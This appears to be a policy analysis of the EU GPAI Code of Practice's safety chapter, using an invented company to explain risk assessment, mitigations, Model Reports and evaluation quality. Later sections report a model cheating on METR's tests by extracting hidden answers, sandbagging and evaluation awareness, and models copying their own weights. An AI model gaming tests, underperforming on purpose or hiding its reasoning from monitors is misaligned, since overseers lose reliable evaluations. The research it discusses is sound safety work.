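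The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this division of roles because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It contains a detailed checklist and compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries. The Commission published it on 28 October 2026, almost three months after its enforcement powers began, so companies had written their first Frameworks without it.

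While the model trains, Aldine runs lighter tests at points set in its Framework. It can tie these points to time, training compute, the stage of development or the tools the model can use. Testing once every 10^25 FLOP would give six tests over the whole run. These tests can be fully automated and don't have to meet the chapter's quality criteria. But if a result is worrying, Aldine must widen the assessment or start the full one early.

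The company must review the Framework within twelve months of launch, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works or its staff are not following it. In the review, the company assesses whether the measures suit the models expected over the next year and examines every past failure to follow them.

### Identifying the risks

The full assessment must be complete before launch. It begins with a list of systemic risks, as point (b) requires, and four risks are on every signatory's list:

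- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, makes an attack much more damaging, or contributes to an accident.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for instance because it deceives its overseers or copies itself.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
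- *Harmful manipulation*: the model helps someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Aldine can't drop any of the four risks even if its model seems harmless. It must also look for others, using the chapter's three-stage process. First, the company lists risks that could be systemic, based on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a long set of examples, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, discrimination, democratic processes, the environment, concentration of power and sexual images of children. It must also consider past incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models.

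The company then analyses the nature and sources of each risk. To be systemic, a risk must have the three characteristics in the Act's definition. The first is that it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Six more characteristics count in favour of treating a risk as systemic. The risk may, for example, grow with the number of users, develop faster than anyone can respond, or be very hard to reverse.

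The sources of risk include the model's capabilities, such as long-term planning, and its propensities, which are tendencies such as inventing facts or discriminating. They also include its circumstances, such as its access to tools and the amount of human oversight. A model can therefore pose a risk because of how Aldine intends to distribute it, even if an identical model in a closed laboratory would not.

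Finally, the company decides which risks are systemic for this model. If Aldine expects millions of people to use its model as a companion, emotional dependence would be a candidate systemic risk under public mental health, because its effect grows with the number of users. Aldine would still have to decide whether the dependence is specific to the most advanced models or older chatbots cause it just as easily.

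### The dispute over fundamental rights

The last stage leaves much to the provider's judgement, and this was the most contested part of the drafting. The third draft, from March 2025, separated mandatory risks from those that providers could choose to consider. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* notes that earlier drafts had called the second category "additional" and the third called it "optional". The optional list contained most of the risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

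The members of the European Parliament and national representatives who had negotiated the Act protested to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) said that making the assessment of such risks voluntary "was never the intention" of the political agreement on the Act. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that the draft also made it voluntary to assess the risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

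The drafters had several reasons. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, one was that a developer cannot know everything that other companies will build with its model, so those companies should answer for products that violate people's rights. Another was the Act's wording. In a statement on the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs said the core of the definition of systemic risk is that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and they wanted the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks at the frontier. Tech Policy Press reports that a participant in a workshop on the third draft spoke of reducing the burden on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

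CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) rejects this reading of the Act as too narrow. The definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and one of the Act's recitals lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) adds that risks to rights depend on how a developer pre-trains, sets up and fine-tunes its model. Companies further down the supply chain have little control over most of those choices.

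The argument about downstream use is the weaker of the drafters' two main arguments. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is also a downstream user, yet cyber offence is on the mandatory list. The argument from the definition is harder to answer. If a language model rates loan applicants with foreign names as worse risks, less capable models probably do the same, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones. But a more capable model may be the first that banks trust with the task, in which case the harm does depend on its capabilities in a way.

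The final text is a compromise. It drops the word "optional" and includes risks to fundamental rights among the five types of risk that every signatory must consider. If a provider finds that such a risk is systemic, it must use the same scenarios, tests and estimates as for cyber offence. The only formal concession is that it may use other acceptance criteria where risk tiers don't suit the risk. The description of harmful manipulation also mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights. But discrimination and privacy are still not on the mandatory list, and a provider can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of either kind.

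Reactions were mixed. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* calls the final text a significant step for fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on these rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He also joined other members in accusing the Commission of allowing last-minute changes that weakened public transparency and risk assessment.

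When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, it said the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "such as risks to fundamental rights and safety", as Asianet Newsable reports in *EU releases AI code as Alphabet, OpenAI review participation*. This confirms that the duty covers fundamental rights, but not that any particular risk to them is systemic. The Commission's more detailed work on rights in 2026 concerned finished products. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a draft template for an assessment that some organisations must make before they use a high-risk AI system. That duty begins on 2 December 2027, three months after Aldine's launch, so until then the drafters' assumption that others in the chain will deal with such risks is partly unsupported.

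The Model Report provides one check on the provider's judgement. Aldine must describe in the report how it went through the five types of risk, and the AI Office can object if Aldine dismissed discrimination in a single sentence. Civil society groups normally don't see the full report, so they can't do the same.

### From scenarios to estimates

For each risk on its final list, Aldine writes one or more scenarios describing how the harm could happen. In a scenario for cyber offence, a criminal group without expert skills might use the model to break into hospital networks in several countries and demand a ransom. Aldine chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, provided both are appropriate to the risk. This step and most of the following ones serve point (b), while the model evaluations serve point (a).

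Aldine then gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model. The chapter suggests sources such as research papers, incident databases, expert interviews, forecasts and the capabilities of competing models. In the hospital case, Aldine would want to know how past ransomware groups got in, which steps took them longest and whether other models already help with those steps. It has to take the answers into account when it designs its tests. If criminals can easily buy stolen passwords, for example, Aldine would learn little about the risk by testing whether its model can guess passwords.

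The model evaluations come next. Aldine must use methods that are at least state of the art, which the chapter defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what providers generally accept as best practice. The suggested methods include:

- question sets and other benchmarks;
- practical tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network;
- red-teaming;
- studies of human uplift, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model;
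- "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have an unwanted trait so that they can study it.

Aldine doesn't have to use all of these, but it must include open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour that nobody predicted. An appendix sets quality criteria for all the tests in the full assessment and normally requires independent outside evaluators.

Test scores alone do not show how likely the harm is. A model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks might still fail at a step that a hospital attack requires. The company therefore has to model the risk by setting out the steps that lead from the model's abilities to the harm. For the hospitals, these might be finding a flaw in the software, writing code that exploits it, spreading through the network and encrypting patient records. The tests give evidence on whether the model can carry out individual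 steps, and the information gathered earlier helps in estimating other factors, such as how often hospitals detect an intruder in time.

The analysis ends with an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm. Aldine might put the chance of such an attack at 5–10% a year and the damage at €100–500 million. Multiplying the two low figures together, and then the two high ones, gives an expected loss of €5 million to €50 million a year, a tenfold range even though each input looks fairly precise. The chapter would also accept an estimate in words alone, such as "unlikely" with "high impact". This flexibility is sensible when data is scarce, but it makes it hard for the AI Office to compare two companies' estimates of the same risk.

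Aldine then compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its Framework, adding a safety margin. It may go ahead with developing, launching or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

### Safety mitigations

If Aldine finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment, reusing any parts that are still valid. Safety mitigations, which serve point (b), change what the model does or what people can do with it. The chapter's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first.

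The chapter requires mitigations to be appropriate and robust enough against people who try to defeat them, given how the company distributes the model, but it doesn't prescribe particular ones. In the hospital scenario, Aldine could train the model to refuse to write ransomware and add a separate filter to block such requests. Both measures would have to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. If Aldine published the weights, the filter would give almost no protection, because anyone could run the model without it and could probably train away the refusals too. Aldine would then have to rely on measures that are harder to undo, such as removing data before training.

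The more the release depends on a mitigation, the more thoroughly the company must test it. The assessment should also consider whether the mitigation will still work later, since users often share new jailbreaks soon after a launch.

### Security mitigations

Security mitigations address point (d) by protecting the model from theft and sabotage. They matter well before launch, because someone who copies the weights during training can later use the model without its safeguards. Aldine must first set a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to withstand, including two compulsory kinds.

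The first are outside attackers who do not work for a state. Samwald and colleagues define them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Such a group has extensive attack infrastructure but no prior access to the company.

The second group is insiders, including disgruntled employees, industrial spies, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company's systems or sabotage the training of other models.

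The chapter does not mention foreign intelligence services. Aldine must add any other attackers it expects, given its models' current and expected capabilities, so a company at the frontier could hardly leave states out. Still, the chapter gives a size and a budget for only one attacker, and a wealthy state could easily exceed both.

An appendix lists the security measures. Those for unreleased weights include a register of every device that holds a copy, encryption in storage and transit, limits on who can enter the data centre, and checks at least every six months on who and what has access. To guard against insiders, Aldine must run background checks on staff, run models in isolated environments and check the training data for signs of tampering. It must then test its defences, including with attacks by its own or hired hackers. It can replace the listed measures with others that achieve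 the same objective, but has to justify each replacement in the Model Report.

A model is exempt from all of this if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Aldine's model would presumably be exempt early in its training run. The duty ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

### The Model Report

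By launch, Aldine must give the AI Office a Model Report, which documents the evaluations under point (a) and the risk management under point (b). The Framework covers the whole company, while the Model Report explains why it is acceptable to release this one model. Its main contents are:

- a description of the model, its development and its expected uses, together with the principles that Aldine wants it to follow and its system prompt (the standing instructions that it receives before a user's first message);
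- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- the results of every step above, including a comparison of each risk with and without mitigations;
- all relevant evaluation results, how the evaluators obtained them, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, if confidentiality allows;
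- Aldine's plans for developing the model over the next six months;
- developments that could change the risks of AI more widely, such as a much more efficient way of training models.

The random samples are useful because a faulty test may not be apparent from the score alone. If the model failed a hacking task only because the test software crashed, five samples may reveal the crash, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

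If the AI Office considers that Aldine is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, in this case by 22 September. It must then provide an interim report without delay, justifying the release and describing any developments that change the wider risks. Even without this extension, the report may arrive on launch day, and the chapter does not require the AI Office to approve the launch. In practice, the company decides on the release and the AI Office checks the decision afterwards, unless the two have been in contact during training, as the Commission hopes.

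In late 2026, The Future Society and other organisations warned in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. The Model Report gives the AI Office some information to verify, but it contains only a small part of what the provider knows.

### After launch

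Aldine must update its Model Report whenever it has reason to believe that the justification for the release no longer holds. This could happen because the model has gained new tools or abilities, people use it differently than expected, a similar model has caused a serious incident, or researchers have developed a better test that casts doubt on the old results.

Suppose in November 2027 Aldine wants to let the model control a web browser. If this could materially undermine the justification, Aldine must repeat the full assessment and finish the new report before customers get the feature. For changes Aldine doesn't make itself, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do this. In both cases, the AI Office must receive the new report within five business days of its internal approval.

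A provider also sends an update every six months on its most capable models. If Aldine has sent no other update, the first is due by 1 March 2028. Aldine doesn't have to send one if the model, its tools and its tendencies have not changed, or if a more capable model will replace it on the market in less than a month. The second exception saves work on a model that will soon no longer be the provider's most capable, although many customers may go on using it for years.

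Aldine learns of most of these changes through monitoring, which serves point (b) and supplies information for point (c). The suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-protecting analysis of usage data. Where Aldine builds the model into its own products, such as a chatbot, it must monitor the model there. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards.

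According to CADE, the AI Office explained at the July 2026 Taskforce meeting how usage data can supplement pre-release tests. A test can only cover uses its designers thought of, while usage data might show, for example, that customers have connected the model to industrial machinery. The Commission asked providers about monitoring, among other things, in its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

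Companies can also monitor a model's chain of thought, the intermediate text that some models write before answering. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Under the Code, a provider that finds its model's reasoning less legible should mention this in the Model Report, because legibility affects how well some safeguards work.

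If monitoring reveals a serious incident, Commitment 9, which implements point (c), requires a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

### What the public can read

Most of this paperwork goes only to the authorities.

| Document | Who receives it | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | AI Office, in full | A summary, if necessary |
| Model Report | AI Office, in full unless national security law prevents it | A summary, if necessary |
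| Detailed records of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | AI Office, on request, for at least ten years after launch | Nothing |
| Serious incident reports | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Nothing |
| Criteria for choosing outside evaluators after launch | Anyone | The full text |
| Procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities | Anyone | The full text |

"If necessary" means a company must publish a summary only to the extent that this helps assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Aldine initially makes this judgement itself. A summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the mitigations, but only at a high level.

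CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, criticises these limits because they greatly reduce public scrutiny of companies. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as the exact questions in a test on biological weapons, but those reasons don't justify withholding even a summary.

### Relief for smaller companies and safer models

The chapter makes some allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. These companies can give less detail in the Model Report if they lack the capacity, and can ask the AI Office for help finding outside evaluators and giving them access. They can have one board member oversee the risks instead of a committee, and periodic checks by the board instead of an internal audit team. The tests, security measures and deadlines for incident reports are the same as for large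 companies.

A company of any size can save more work if its model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Suppose that Aldine later trains a cheaper model that still exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It can use its first model as a "safe reference model" if that model has gone through the full process, the AI Office has its report and nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

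- Aldine foresees no materially different scenario for that risk.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk.
- Aldine knows of no difference between the models, for instance in their safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

If the new model meets these conditions for every risk on its list, Aldine can skip outside evaluators, six-monthly updates and a published summary. It must still identify the risks and run the benchmarks, because it could not otherwise know whether the conditions hold. If the first model later loses its status as a reference model, for example because a serious incident shows that its risks were not acceptable, Aldine has six months to find another reference model or carry out the steps it skipped.

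## What makes a test good enough

Under Article 55(1)(a), providers must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It is hard for a test to be both standardised and state of the art, because evaluators usually agree on a standard protocol only after many of them have used it for some time, while state-of-the-art methods are new and few people have tried them. The Code of Practice adds quality criteria, which help but leave a lot to the provider's judgement.

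### Standardised protocols without a standard

"Standardised" most obviously means that a recognised standards body has adopted the protocol. Article 40 provides for harmonised standards for general-purpose models as well as for high-risk systems (*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have so far been drafting them only for high-risk systems. The Commission's *General FAQ* on standardisation lists ten subjects on which it has requested standards, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. All ten concern AI systems, and none covers the evaluation of general-purpose models.

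Even the high-risk standards are behind schedule, as the overview *Standard Setting* notes. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted measures they called exceptional to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The committee responsible dates from June 2021, so the work will have taken more than five years even if it meets the new target. The Commission must then review each standard before it gives a presumption of conformity. A standard for model evaluation that took as long would probably describe tests for models no longer in use.

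Until then, "standardised" could be read in two looser ways. A protocol could count as standardised if evaluators commonly use it, as they do public benchmarks or Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source program for running evaluations. Or it could count if the provider fixes it in advance and applies it the same way to every model, so that results are comparable. The second reading is much easier to satisfy, since a provider could standardise a bad test of its own. The Code slightly favours common tools, because it accepts the use of technical evaluation standards and publicly available tools as evidence that a result is reproducible.

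Governments are also developing common protocols by testing models together. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes one such exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies that study and test models. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The Act gives no special status to a protocol that several governments have tried out, but critics could hardly object that a provider using it had made up its own test.

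### The state of the art

The Code defines the state of the art as going beyond the methods that providers accept as best practice, so companies can't lower the requirement by agreeing among themselves. An outdated hacking benchmark would not be state of the art, even if every provider used it and considered it best practice.

A recital of the Code allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. For example, if a model could not write working code, a simple programming test would be enough to show that it can't carry out a cyberattack. But the measure on model evaluations requires them to be "at least state-of-the-art" and does not repeat the exception, so a cautious signatory would use the exception only in very clear cases.

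There is no official list of state-of-the-art methods. A signatory must record why it chose a method and show that record to the AI Office on request. This is awkward when the state-of-the-art method is a large, expensive experiment that only one research group has managed to run. The Code encourages cheaper alternatives if a provider can show that they lead to equal or better safety, but someone may have to run the expensive experiment at least once to make the comparison.

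### The quality criteria in Appendix 3

The tests in the full risk assessment must meet the criteria in Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter. Samwald and colleagues wrote these criteria mostly in general terms, with very few numbers.

| Part | What it covers | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | None |
| 3.2 | Elicitation | None |
| 3.3 | Tests of safeguards | None |
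| 3.4 | Staff, model access, information, time and computing power | Three years' work experience as one possible qualification; 20 business days as an example of enough time |

*Internal validity* means that the result is as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological errors. Using more tasks makes the result more precise. If Aldine, the invented company, finds that its model solves 12 out of 20 hacking tasks, the score is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 82%. If the model solves 300 out of 500 tasks, the score is the same, but the interval narrows to between 56% and 64%. Other ways to show internal validity include repeating the test under different conditions, keeping the test questions out of the training data, and reading what the model did instead of relying on the score.

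*External validity* means that the result is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Aldine's simulated hospital network may have no security staff to notice an intruder. If so, a successful attack in the simulation is weaker evidence that the model could attack a real hospital network. The Code suggests documenting such differences and testing in a variety of environments.

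*Reproducibility* means that someone using the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. Independent researchers can show that a test is reproducible by repeating it. For tests on subjects such as biological weapons, where publication would be dangerous, a provider can give the data and code to the AI Office through a secure channel.

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to bring out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it tools, writing better prompts, fine-tuning it or letting it reason for longer. A test with poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The Code requires evaluators to at least match both the elicitation that misusers in the relevant scenario could achieve and the way customers will probably use the model, including the tools they connect to it.

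In Aldine's scenario of a ransomware attack on hospitals, the criminals can try again after a failed attempt. If the model finds a way into a network in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A test with one attempt per network would correctly measure the 5%, but the relevant figure for a criminal group with time and patience is the 92%.

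Elicitation must also minimise the risk that the model deceives the evaluators. The Code's definition of deception expressly includes detecting a test and deliberately performing worse, which researchers call sandbagging.

Under Appendix 3.3, the evaluators have to find out whether safeguards work as planned, whether people have got around them and whether they are likely to become less effective. Safeguards can also distort a capability test. If Aldine's model refuses a hacking task, the refusal shows that the refusal training worked on that prompt, but not whether the model could have done the task. Aldine therefore needs results with the safeguards off to measure the model's capability, and results with them on, under attack, to measure how well they protect.

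Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluation teams have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes a version with the fewest safeguards, the model's chain of thought and its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). The teams also need relevant information, such as the system prompt and earlier test results. They must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk itself. A doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years of relevant work can indicate this expertise. Their budget must cover repeated runs and engineers who look for software bugs that lower the scores.

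The 20 business days include designing, debugging, running and analysing the test. To launch on 1 September 2027, Aldine would have to start by 4 August, which would leave no time to fix any problems the tests revealed. The 20-day figure is only an example, and some methods take far longer.

A provider could formally meet all of these criteria and still learn little about the risk from its test, because the Code sets no minimum sample size or maximum error. Three recent evaluations show how this can happen even when the evaluators are competent and open about their methods.

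### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial so far of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

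Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many would complete the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

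| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, only people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The trial found no significant difference on the main question. The group with language models did better in cell culture, but the difference was statistically significant only among participants who attended nearly all sessions. The language-model group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. Across the four tasks after the introductory one, a larger share of this group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

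The trial's design was strong in most respects that matter for internal validity. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the analysis plan after it had started but before they knew which participants had used language models. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. However, the trial had low statistical power, meaning a low probability of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but the actual figure was about a third of that. They calculated afterwards that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

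A standard approximation shows how large the trial should have been. To have a 90% chance of detecting an increase from a success rate of p₁ to p₂, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. With the rates the researchers expected, 18.8% and 40.4%, this gives a little over 70, close to the 75 or so per group they had planned. With a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% it gives about 350, or 700 people in total. Very few organisations could run a laboratory trial of that size, and certainly not within 20 business days.

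The researchers also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success in a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit. A much larger one is unlikely, and there may be no benefit. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been.

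Elicitation is the other weak point, depending on whom the test is meant to represent. All participants had four hours of training in using language models. Of those who could use the models in the trial, 40% never uploaded an image for analysis, and the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences. This level of elicitation is probably quite realistic for a beginner acting alone, but it falls short of what a group could achieve with an experienced member or with software built for biological research. A provider whose list of scenarios includes such a group would have to test that scenario separately. The trial ran with the safety classifiers off, which was the right choice for measuring capability.

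A provider releasing a model in late 2026 could not use the trial as the evaluation of that model, because the participants used models from mid-2025. The trial would still be valuable as what the Code calls model-independent information. It suggests that beginners still find practical skills difficult even when a model answers written biology questions better than experts do. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The method of recording each step would be worth copying, since it revealed differences that the final success rates did not.

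### A time horizon between 11 and 270 hours

The second case had nearly the opposite problem. The test was quick enough to cover a new model, but the score depended on a single decision about how to count. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that tried to measure the model's time horizon. METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the time horizon.

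GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, more than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In some tasks, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests for checking its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate changed enormously depending on how METR scored such attempts.

| Scoring of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
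|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not counted at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper limit of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work. Even the full set of 228 tasks had only five of 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

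The evaluation's main weakness is internal validity. A confidence interval normally covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks, but here the choice of scoring rule affected the result more than that uncertainty did. Undetected cheating would add further error. Reproducibility is also in doubt. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so another competent team could get a different result from the same model just by using different prompts or instructions.

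How to score cheating depends on the risk being tested. When testing whether a model can do AI research without human help, cheating should count as a failure, since a research result that passes the automated checks without being correct is useless. But a model that finds and exploits a flaw in the test environment has shown the skill that evaluators of cyber offence are worried about. A single figure from METR would therefore be misleading if used for both purposes.

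METR had comparatively good access. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. METR judged that the model's capabilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. This is reasonable expert judgement, but it means that the independent measurement contributed less to the conclusion than OpenAI's own data did.

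A provider could cite the evaluation in a Model Report as evidence that its model cheats and hides misbehaviour, which METR documented well, but not as evidence that the model stays below a limit. If Aldine had set a risk tier at a time horizon of 40 hours, a similar result would put its model below the tier when cheating counts as a failure and above it otherwise. The Code requires a safety margin for such uncertainties. With a spread this large, any sensible margin would require Aldine to treat the model as having reached the tier until a better test was available.

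METR was somewhat reassured by the visible misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR might be more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can only avoid detection during a test if it has some idea that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This awareness can make a dangerous model look incapable, if it underperforms on purpose, or make a badly behaved model look harmless. It can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model behaves badly because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences.

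In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that awareness of being tested rose during the training of OpenAI's o3 model. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published on OpenAI's research blog, returned to this finding and examined a stage of training meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. In tests of whether the model behaved as intended, the share of cases in which it wrote in its chain of thought that it was taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although nobody had trained it on tests of this kind. The earlier study had also found that this awareness affected how often the model misbehaved, so the test results partly reflected the model's beliefs about being tested.

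These percentages count only the cases in which the model wrote its suspicion down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe one test in which the model could falsify records. Its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% at the end of that training stage to 0.7% in the released version, while the share of cases in which it reasoned in writing about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may still think about who is checking but no longer write it down. The researchers could not yet tell which, even with OpenAI's access to the model.

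A more recent study, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), measured the ability directly by giving 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions on whether the transcript came from a test. The study summarised the answers as an AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition 1.

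The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and for each of the three companies with closed models in the study, the newest model did best. None of these was as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the latest models on the market may well score higher.

Measurements of awareness can also lack internal validity. Li and colleagues found that every model that judged the conversations rated those written by Claude models as more like real use. The identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, when it should have explained none. A fixed set of questions also underestimated some models by up to 0.08, so the researchers chose the best questions for each model.

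The study shows how well models can identify a test when asked. They may notice less when nobody asks, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the models would act on their suspicions. The result also depends on the models answering honestly, which is hard to assume when the concern is deception. Still, the scores are high enough that a provider can't just assume its model fails to notice tests.

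Evaluation awareness is chiefly a problem of external validity, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently with real users. It is less serious when a model passes a capability test, since a model can't fake an ability it lacks unless it cheats. A low score on a dangerous task is harder to interpret, and good behaviour in a test of honesty or obedience is harder still. A provider can rely on such a result only if it has also checked whether awareness changed the model's behaviour.

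Evaluators can only partly account for models recognising that they are being tested. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable each test is alongside its result. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also find the internal patterns associated with suspecting a test, suppress them and see whether the model behaves differently. Outsiders can't normally do that with closed models, but the Code's provisions on model access would allow it where appropriate. OpenAI's experience suggests that training a model to stop writing about tests is a bad idea, because it could hide the problem from evaluators without solving it.

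### Procedure, results or public justification

In each of these cases, the evaluators did careful work and published the weaknesses themselves, but a provider could use the results only with major reservations. There are at least three views on what makes such tests adequate under Article 55.

One view is that a test is adequate if the provider followed a good procedure. The Code largely takes this approach, and CSET (2025) describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond what companies were doing at the time. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, and even those tests seemed to lack validity. A required procedure is a clear improvement, and companies can plan for it. The AI Office can also check whether they followed it without first settling difficult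 scientific questions.

The biology trial shows the limits of this view. It had a better procedure than most AI evaluations but was too small to answer its main question. Someone checking only the procedure might have approved the trial and read "no significant difference" as a sign of safety.

The alternative is to require a particular result. For the model, this could be a maximum level of danger for all providers. Providers currently choose their own limits, which CSET thinks leaves room for commercial interests, although the Code at least makes them choose in advance. A common limit would make models comparable, but judging by the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be hard to enforce. A company whose model exceeded the limit would have a strong incentive to choose a scoring method that brought it back under.

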